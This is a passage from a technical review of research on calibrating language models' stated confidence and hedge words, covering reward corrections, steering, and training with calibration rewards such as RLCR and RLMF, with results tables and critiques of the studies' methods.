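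They then trained supervised versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,480 prompts. Ordinary PPO used the prompts unchanged. A second run used the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The evaluation covered six question sets, each tested with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. The table averages the published results over these 12 settings.

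| ECE / AUROC / accuracy | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.387 / 0.560 / 54.9% | 0.369 / 0.560 / 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 / 0.562 / 59.2% | 0.369 / 0.548 / 59.5% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.403 / 0.522 / 58.8% | 0.373 / 0.545 / 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 / 0.564 / 60.2% | 0.299 / 0.559 / 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 / 0.558 / 59.7% | 0.324 / 0.568 / 59.7% |

Ordinary PPO did not worsen calibration overall in Leng and colleagues' results, although they write that it did. ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 settings, and on average it fell for Llama and did not change for Mistral. This is partly because accuracy improved. Llama's accuracy rose by more than four points, while its average stated confidence rose from about 94% to 95%. These confidence figures are inferred by adding ECE to accuracy, which assumes that the model is overconfident at every level.

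Asking for confidence during training did more harm, at least to Llama, whose implied average confidence reached 99%. On direct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was right 10.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5, which together mean it claimed full confidence in every answer. The biased reward model directly affected the stated number only when training gave the language model chances to state one. Ordinary preference tuning may offer few such chances, which would help explain why GPT-4's numbers stayed informative.

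### PPO-M and PPO-C

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. For each prompt $x$, Leng and colleagues make four responses: the chosen response $y_c$ with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$, and the rejected response $y_r$ with each. They then fine-tune the reward model $R$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr)$$

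The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on bad ones. As the last row of the reward-model table shows, the corrected model favoured the high confidence score on only 38% of rejected responses, and it judged responses without confidence scores about as well as before. PPO then uses this reward model, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts include a confidence request.

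PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence line from a response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average of recent scores, $\bar r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the average score is 2. A response that scores 3 receives a reward of 3.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 2.4 if it states 0.2. A response that scores 1 receives 0.2 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.6 if it states 0.2. Neither method needs anyone to label answers as correct.

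Both methods lowered average ECE well below either PPO run without reducing accuracy. In the step-by-step GSM8K test, for example, Llama's ECE was 0.257 after ordinary PPO, 0.191 after PPO-M and 0.155 after PPO-C, and its accuracy was 73.9%, 77.0% and 76.4% respectively.

However, AUROC hardly improved over the supervised models. The corrected models claimed less confidence overall but were not much better at claiming less on wrong answers than on right ones. The form of the PPO-C reward may be partly responsible. The reward is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to claim full confidence if the response will probably score above average and none otherwise, and a claim of 0.7 never earns the most. (A later section covers scoring rules that do reward an honest 0.7.) The running average is also a doubtful substitute for correctness, because a correct answer to a kind of prompt that usually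 scores low would train the model to state low confidence.

Training seems able to improve how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Leng and colleagues added the two terms of the PPO-M loss to DPO and used this combined loss to train a Mistral model that had already been through DPO. Average AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, and average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224. Further training on the same response pairs without confidence scores lowered ECE to 0.283 but raised AUROC only to 0.575, so most of the improvement in ranking came from including the scores.

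### The same answer in the model's turn and in the user's

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They used pretrained and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each MMLU question, they inserted each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that option.

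One study measured models' confidence in three ways. The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives the token "true" when judging whether an answer is correct. The other two asked the model for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Expected calibration error (ECE) was worse after tuning on all three. For percentages, it averaged 0.393 in the pretrained models and 0.608 in the tuned models with their chat template. Comparisons of stated confidence with a pretrained baseline are rare, but ECE favors vague answers here. Since one option in four is right, a model that always said 50% would have an ECE of 0.25 without knowing any of the answers.

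In the main experiment, the same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table shows how many percentage points more confidence the tuned models gave the answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn.

| Extra confidence in the model's own turn | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
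| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The difference varied widely between models. For percentages on MMLU, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the tuned models' average ECE from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as an easy correction. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

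The comparison was imperfect because the two conditions had different opening instructions, and the question referred to "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The models also had not chosen the answers labelled as theirs, and three quarters of those answers were wrong. With so many wrong answers, lowering confidence across all answers will tend to improve ECE. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the correction helps users find the errors.

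The extra confidence may support the stylistic reading, since the answer is the same and only the role has changed, but there is a sensible reason for some of it. In ordinary use, a model's turn contains the answer it favoured. A model that is right on 70% of questions should be more confident in such an answer than in an option picked at random, which is right 25% of the time. The experiment broke that link by forcing the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism. The stated number probably reflects both an estimate of whether the answer is correct and an assumption about whoever gave it.

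### Requested numbers and unprompted hedges

A model asked for a probability has to give one. In ordinary prose, it can leave its uncertainty out, and whether it does also depends on brevity, tone and what raters liked. Training can therefore change a model's hedging without changing the probabilities it states when asked. Raters judge the wording of every answer, while requests for a probability may be rare in the training data.

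How a model is asked for its confidence matters more than whether it answers in numbers or words. GPT-4 gave useful reports in words when Tian and colleagues offered it a list of phrases to choose from. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default prompting but improved with explicit prompting or supervised fine-tuning.

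*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so hedging was somewhat informative, but about three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. Used as a confidence score, the wording had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

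That value is low partly because hedges were rare. The published rates imply that the models hedged about 17% of their answers. Even if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer, scoring answers only as hedged or unhedged would have given an AUROC of only about 0.69. A stated probability can take many values and has no such limit, so comparing the AUROCs directly is biased against hedges.

The same study contains better evidence that hedges are missing. Some questions didn't specify what they referred to, so models had to guess. Models got 52.0% of these wrong, but hedged those wrong answers about as often as wrong answers to fully specified questions (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be chance). They stated what they had assumed or pointed out the missing context in only 5.7% of answers.

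### Testing for all three in one model

A model could have usable information about its errors, report it when asked, and still hedge by habit in ordinary prose. The evidence so far for each of these comes from different models and questions, so it does not show that all three are true of any one model.

The first part needs a measure that does not rely on what the model writes. A classifier trained on the model's activations, like the one in *The Alignment Paradox*, could be used if it also worked on new questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads such an internal estimate of accuracy and steers the stated confidence to match it. This lowered calibration error in every model tested, which suggests that the models had information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect.

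For the second part, the model would first answer in ordinary prose, without being asked about its confidence. The researchers would then remove the hedges from the answer, so that the model couldn't base its number on them, and ask in a fresh conversation how likely the answer is to be right. They would ask once with the answer in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, to see how much the number depends on the role. An AUROC well above 0.5 in both versions would mean the model can report what it knows.

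The third part requires comparing how often the model hedges at equal confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 200 medical answers and 200 geography answers and is right on 90% of each set, but hedges 45% of the medical answers and 5% of the geography ones. The model's uncertainty cannot explain the difference, but higher stakes might justify it, so the researchers should also vary something that changes neither difficulty nor stakes, such as whether the user writes formally or casually.

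The researchers would also have to check whether, within each topic, the model hedges more as its stated probability falls. If it does, the hedges still carry information about its stated confidence despite the habit, and a reader who knows the topic can allow for the extra hedging. If the model hedges equally often at stated probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, the hedges come from habit alone. To attribute the habit to preference tuning, the researchers would have to run the same test on checkpoints from before and after tuning.

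## Whether hedge words follow the model's own uncertainty

A hedge can follow a model's uncertainty even if people would misread it. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" only when about 80% of its repeated answers agree. The word would then reliably indicate the model's confidence, although a person might use it for something closer to even odds. Earlier tests of faithfulness scored hedges by how doubtful they sound to people, so this model would have done badly.

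In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether each model uses words like "perhaps" with a consistent meaning, even if that meaning differs between models. They tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on 11 question sets that differed in subject, format and difficulty. The prompt told the models to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one marker of uncertainty per sentence, so the results describe hedges that the researchers requested.

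### The confidence behind a marker

To measure a model's confidence in a sentence $s$, Liu and Cohan sampled $K$ more responses to the same question and had another language model judge which of them contradicted the sentence. The confidence is the share that did not:

$$\mathrm{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[R_k \text{ contradicts } s]$$

If two of ten further responses contradict "It is probably Nouakchott", the confidence is 0.8. Liu and Cohan averaged this value over all the sentences in a question set that contain the same marker, and called the average the marker internal confidence. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with confidences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 0.8. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, and left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times.

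This measure relies on agreement among samples, so if a tuned model repeats its answers whether or not it knows the facts, every marker will appear to signal high confidence. Liu and Cohan report that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a question set, so the measure did not give every sentence a high score, but most sentences could still have been near the top of that range.

### The same word on different questions

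Liu and Cohan split a question set into two parts. They averaged the model's confidence in sentences with a given marker in one part, then used that average to predict its confidence in each sentence with the same marker in the other part. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they took the average from a different question set, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

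The low error within a question set does not show that the choice of marker matters. If a model's confidence is close to 0.9 in nearly every sentence, a constant guess of 0.9 will nearly always be within 0.1, whatever the marker. None of the study's seven measures compares the error with that of a guess based on the question set's average.

It is more useful to compare two kinds of variation, both expressed as a standard deviation divided by the mean: how much the confidence behind a single marker varies across question sets, and how much confidence varies among the markers within one set. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the average rank correlation between question sets, which is 1 if a model's markers always have the same order of confidence and about 0 if the order is random.

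| Model | Prediction error, same set / other set | One marker across sets | Different markers within a set | Rank correlation, with / without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 / 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.79 / 0.47 |
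| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.27 |

In 12 of the 13 models, the meaning of a single marker varied more across question sets than meanings varied between markers within a set. A reader who learned what a model's "probably" means on history questions could easily misjudge it on science questions.

Liu and Cohan also conclude that the markers within a set are too close together to distinguish levels of confidence well, but this depends on the model. A typical variation in the table is 0.20, the same as for three markers with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and a reader could make good use of markers that far apart. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the variation was only 0.08, as it would be for markers at 0.81, 0.90 and 0.99, so nearly all their markers must have stood for about the same confidence.

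Some of the variation across sets comes from difficulty. In eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a marker correlated at 0.6 or higher with the model's accuracy on the question set, so a marker stood for more confidence on easy sets than on hard ones. The same would happen if a model chose its markers at random, because each marker's average would then be the average for the set. The order of markers within a set is a better test, since difficulty alone cannot produce a stable order.

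### Whether there is a hedge, and which one

The order looked much less stable for most models when Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences from the ranking. With those sentences included, the rank correlation was 0.68 or more in 11 of the 13 models. Removing them lowered it from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3 32B.

One fixed item can produce a high rank correlation by itself. Suppose a model has $n$ markers, unhedged sentences always rank highest, and the rest are in random order. The expected rank correlation between two question sets is then

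$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

which is 0.6 for four markers. The figures before the removal therefore say little about whether "probably" reliably stands for more confidence than "perhaps".

Whether a sentence is hedged does seem to be informative across subjects, presumably because models contradict their unhedged sentences least often. This fits the 2023 finding by Zhou and colleagues that hedged answers were less accurate. The choice of hedge adds less information, but it still adds some. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the correlation was still positive in all five models in the table, and in Qwen3 1.7B it did not fall at all. In larger models, markers also tended to form a few distinct clusters by confidence, while in smaller models they tended to form one main cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.32 even when unhedged sentences were included.

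Some hedges appear to be unnecessary. Liu and Cohan compared the model's confidence when it used each marker with how decisive the marker sounds to people. In the models they plotted, the gap tended to be larger for markers used at high confidence. When confidence is close to 1, a large gap must mean the wording sounds more doubtful than the model's repeated answers warrant. The prompt had asked for markers only when the model was uncertain, so these hedges seem to be habitual rather than signs of doubt.

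In a further test on four models, the prompt stated that the model had good access to its own uncertainty. The markers became less distinct in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the variation among markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### A direction for expressed doubt

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of hedging in models' activations. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to a claim after hearing it. Asked for the 29th largest city in England, a model that replies "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more verbal uncertainty than one that replies "Bournemouth". To measure this, they had a language model score several answers to each question and averaged the scores. A reply of "I don't know" also gets a high score, so the scale covers refusals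 to answer as well as hedges.

Ji and colleagues then collected the questions that a model answered with the most verbal uncertainty and those it answered with the least. They recorded the activations in each layer at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, scaled to length one, as in Fein and colleagues' repair of reward models. But Ji and colleagues compared different questions rather than the same answers with and without a hedge, as Fein and colleagues did, so their direction may also reflect other differences between the questions, such as obscure names.

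The experiments used tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open. From the middle layers onwards, the activations for the two groups of questions formed separate clusters, and the direction separating them was similar across the three question sets. Adding this direction to a model's activations made its answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction taken from TriviaQA had the same effects on answers to the other two sets.

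Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs verbal uncertainty. Their steering results are good evidence that this direction can control how doubtful a model sounds, but they do not rule out other directions with the same effect.

### Expressed doubt and varying answers

Ji and colleagues measured semantic uncertainty as the entropy across several sampled answers, counting answers that implied each other as the same. The table shows how semantic uncertainty correlated with verbal uncertainty before any steering, including for a larger Llama model added at this stage.

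| Correlation of verbal and semantic uncertainty | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The correlation between hedge words and the model's own uncertainty is positive in every case, but ranges from near zero to fairly strong. The smaller models did worst on PopQA, where readers would most need a warning because many of the questions are about obscure subjects.

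Refusals distort these figures because a model that always replies "I don't know" has high verbal uncertainty but zero semantic uncertainty, since all its replies mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues recognise this as an artefact, because such a model is expressing its ignorance correctly. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, so its correlation of 0.05 probably understates the link between the two kinds of uncertainty. The 70B model refused 14% and had a correlation of 0.59. But Mistral refused a similar share, 15%, and had a correlation of only 0.15, so refusals cannot fully explain the low correlations.

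Ji and colleagues report that the models mostly either answered plainly or refused, and rarely gave an answer while expressing doubt about it. The correlations therefore largely show whether refusals, rather than hedges, follow semantic uncertainty.

### Predicting false answers from the mismatch

A confidently worded answer is likely a hallucination if the model's answers to the same question vary. Ji and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicts hallucinations from verbal and semantic uncertainty. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations from semantic uncertainty, from verbal uncertainty, and from both together.

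| AUROC: semantic / verbal / both | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 / 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.76 / 0.75 |

The combination beat semantic uncertainty alone in all nine cases. But it beat the better of the two single measures by less than 0.05 in eight cases and was slightly worse in the ninth.

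Ji and colleagues counted refusals as non-hallucinations, so a very high verbal uncertainty score can rule out a hallucination just because the model gave no answer. This may be why verbal uncertainty did so much better than semantic uncertainty for Qwen on PopQA, where the model refused 37% of the questions. The table is good evidence that wording helps detect hallucinations, but it does not show how much a hedge helps when the model does answer.

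The detector also worked to some extent before the model started its answer. When Ji and colleagues replaced both measures with estimates from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the question, the AUROC was 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA. The activations thus contained some information about whether the answer would be false, which the model's wording often failed to convey.

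### What steering changes

Ji and colleagues next used the direction to make a model sound more doubtful when its answers varied. When the detector predicted a hallucination, they added the direction to the activations with a strength of

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\mathrm{su}(x) - \mathrm{vu}(x),\ 0,\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{su}$ is semantic uncertainty, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{vu}$ is verbal uncertainty. If semantic uncertainty is 0.8 and verbal uncertainty is 0.3, the strength is 0.5, provided the maximum allows it. If the model already sounds doubtful enough, nothing changes. The table gives averages over the three question sets, before and after steering.

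| Model | Wrong and confident | All wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

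Confident errors became less common in every model, and right answers fell by only about one or two percentage points. For Mistral, about two thirds of the improvement came from refusing more often, which led to fewer wrong answers, and one third came from hedging wrong answers. For Qwen, hedging contributed more than refusals. The same direction can evidently produce either behaviour, and a later section covers its overlap with refusal.

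The method adds verbal uncertainty in proportion to the gap between the two measures, so the higher correlations are not independent support for it. A comparison with random directions is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction of the same strength reduced confident errors on NQ-Open from 40.2% to 35.2%, while the extracted direction reduced them to 26.2%. On TriviaQA, the random direction reduced them from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the extracted direction did only slightly better, at 19.0%. Disturbing the model in any direction when it is about to make an error seems to help somewhat.

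These results suggest that the models could express more doubt than they normally do. But an outside detector determined when the steering added doubt, so a steered model's hedges partly reflect the detector's output.

### Hedges copied from an outside estimate

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, October 2026) found a clear difference in accuracy between levels of hedging, which at first seems to contradict Liu and Cohan's results. Pham and Tran built a system for questions on which a model's own knowledge may conflict with the facts retrieved for it. The model first wrote short notes on what it knew, in six separate runs. A separately trained network then estimated how likely each note was to be true, using evidence such as how many of the six runs had produced it.

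The system passed each note back to the model with one of three labels: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". It also prompted the model to match these labels when stating what it knew. The table shows how often these statements were right.

| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
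| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No marker | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

Accuracy fell steeply as the wording became less certain, so hedge words can distinguish more than two levels of confidence. But the separate network supplied the confidence label, and the model only had to copy it. The study therefore does not show that a model would choose its hedges this well without that label. It also compares hedges with accuracy, not with the model's own uncertainty.

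Qwen also often failed to pass the label on, leaving the marker out of 67% of its answers although the prompt had asked for one. These unmarked answers were right less often than the confident ones and more often than those with "I believe". Ranking them between the two gives the wording an AUROC of about 0.62, based on the published counts. The AUROC is about 0.70 among the marked answers alone, so much of the information was lost because the model left the marker out.

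### Thirty models and a number from 0 to 10

The broadest comparison of expressed and internal confidence uses numerical ratings instead of hedge words. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight sets of questions with fixed options, they compared the rating with the probability the model gave to the option it chose. The average correlation was only 0.135.

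This is partly because both measures often bunched near the top of their range. If a model rates almost every answer 8, 9 or 10, its ratings can't reflect small differences in probability. Zhang and colleagues found that correlations were higher when the ratings were more spread out, but those ratings were also further from the probabilities on average.

The tone of the conversation also affected the ratings. In a test on three models, praise, such as telling the model that its last answer had been perfect, raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81. Criticism raised it to 8.61, and irrelevant remarks raised it too. In each case the correlation between the ratings and the model's probabilities fell, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. The questions had not become easier, so this is evidence for the stylistic reading, at least for ratings. None of these studies ran a comparable test on hedge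 words.

### How much a hedge tells the reader

It helps to turn the correlations into something a reader could use. Suppose expressed doubt and internal uncertainty follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. If an answer sounds more doubtful than the median answer, the chance that the model is also more uncertain than usual about it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With no correlation, this is 50%. It rises to 54% at a correlation of 0.135, the average for the ratings in the 30-model study; 61% at 0.34, the average for verbal uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B; and 70% at 0.60, the average for the 70B model. These percentages are rough because the real scores are not normally distributed and refusals distort some of them.

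Hedges therefore carry some information about a model's uncertainty, but usually not much. Most of that information is in whether the model hedges at all, and the difference between "perhaps" and "probably" adds little, especially across subjects. A hedge is a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because the smaller models stated many wrong answers without hedging.

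Unprompted hedges may be even less informative than prompted ones. Liu and Cohan, like Pham and Tran, told models to mark their uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged without being asked, and their wording did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These findings suggest that hedging is partly a matter of style and partly a reflection of the model's uncertainty. Unhedged sentences hold a steady place in most models' rankings, and the correlations with semantic uncertainty are above zero on at least some question sets, neither of which would be expected if hedging were only a style. But a marker's meaning changes too much from one question set to another for hedging to follow uncertainty closely. The true link may be somewhat stronger than the correlations suggest, since a weak measure of uncertainty could lower all of them.

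### Whether tuning weakened the link

None of these four studies compares the same model's hedges before and after preference tuning. Ji and colleagues used only tuned models, as did Pham and Tran. Liu and Cohan describe their models as RLHF-trained and leave open whether supervised fine-tuning alone would give a different result. The studies therefore cannot show that preference tuning caused the weak link between hedges and uncertainty, which may have been just as weak in the pretrained models.

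Zhang and colleagues compare pretrained and tuned versions, but only for ratings. On the questions with fixed options, the ratings had an average correlation with the model's probabilities of 0.118 in pretrained models and 0.172 in tuned ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The tuned models' ratings were less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the pretrained models.

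They also compared the ratings with semantic uncertainty on TriviaQA, using ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. The correlation was stronger after tuning in nine of the ten pairs, and the average rose from 0.19 to 0.40. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the average rose from −0.03 to 0.08. If anything, these results suggest that post-training makes a model's ratings follow its uncertainty more closely but also makes them too high.

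The prompts may explain part of this improvement, because the examples in the TriviaQA and CoQA prompts had random confidence ratings. A pretrained model may have continued that pattern, whereas a tuned model is more likely to follow the written instruction. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so even a real improvement could have come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning.

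## Training models to hedge only when they are likely to be wrong

Hedges may follow a model's uncertainty only loosely because ordinary training does not reward a closer match. Raters do not see how sure the model was, and a program that checks mathematics gives a lucky guess the same reward as a solution the model was sure of. PPO-M and PPO-C, described earlier, used reward-model scores to make the reward depend on stated confidence, and Ji and colleagues steered the wording of a finished model. The methods in this section train models with rewards for expressing uncertainty well. They also test whether expressed uncertainty can change without changing caution and deference.

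### RLCR: rewarding an honest probability

In RLVR, where a program checks each answer, a model usually earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), is

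$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is the Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for judging forecasts. The table shows what a model earns for stating different levels of confidence when its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
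|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest claim earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$.

The model also cannot gain by giving worse answers. With honest confidence it earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with its chance $p$ of being right. Under the Brier term alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and claiming zero confidence. The logarithmic score, another common rule that rewards honesty, has no upper limit on its penalty and has the same problem even when combined with the reward for correctness. With that combination, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error at zero confidence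 would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs so that the model had reason to be more confident in some answers than others. In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

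| Training and test questions | Pretrained | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics, tested on three mathematics sets | 56.1% / 0.39 / 0.56 | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 47.8% / 0.45 / 0.53 | 52.5% / 0.49 / 0.52 | 50.9% / 0.25 / 0.60 |

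RLCR was more accurate than RLVR or within two points of it, and its ECE was much lower in every row. The paper's statement that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is true only for the unfamiliar questions. On the kind of question used in training, RLVR lowered ECE because accuracy rose. But RLVR's accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% in the first two rows, which suggests that the model reported almost full confidence in every answer.

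The RLVR model had never been trained to state its confidence, which may have made the comparison unfair. Damani and colleagues checked this by prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first, as the RLCR model does, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09, so the reward evidently mattered more than the prompt.

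On HotpotQA, RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to state information it already had. The RLVR model's answer-token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69), but they were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. On the six other question sets, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers better than those probabilities did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.60).

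An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar questions is still poor, and the RLCR model sometimes assigned high confidence to several incompatible answers. The experiment also involved no preference tuning, so it did not test whether the improvement would persist after a later stage in which raters reward confident prose. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the answer.

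### RLMF: confidence first, wording second

Expressing calibrated confidence in prose takes two steps: producing a calibrated number and turning it into a hedge. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their main target is faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty, which they estimate from agreement among repeated samples.

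Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to attach a confidence score to each sentence. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 PopQA questions then rewards confidence scores that match the consistency of the model's samples. It also rewards accuracy, calibration against the truth and the correct format. The algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that earn a reward above the group's average.

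Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) adds a test of self-knowledge. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores will prove faithful, $F_{\text{pred}}$, and training compares this with the measured share, $F_{\text{gold}}$:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of the response's four scores are close enough to count as faithful. If the model predicted 0.75, this part is doubled, and if it predicted 0.25, this part is multiplied by 1.75. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses that it judged correctly.

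In the second stage, a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rewrites the response. It receives suitable hedges for each confidence score, along with details such as the intended audience. A developer can change the style of hedging at this stage without retraining the first model.

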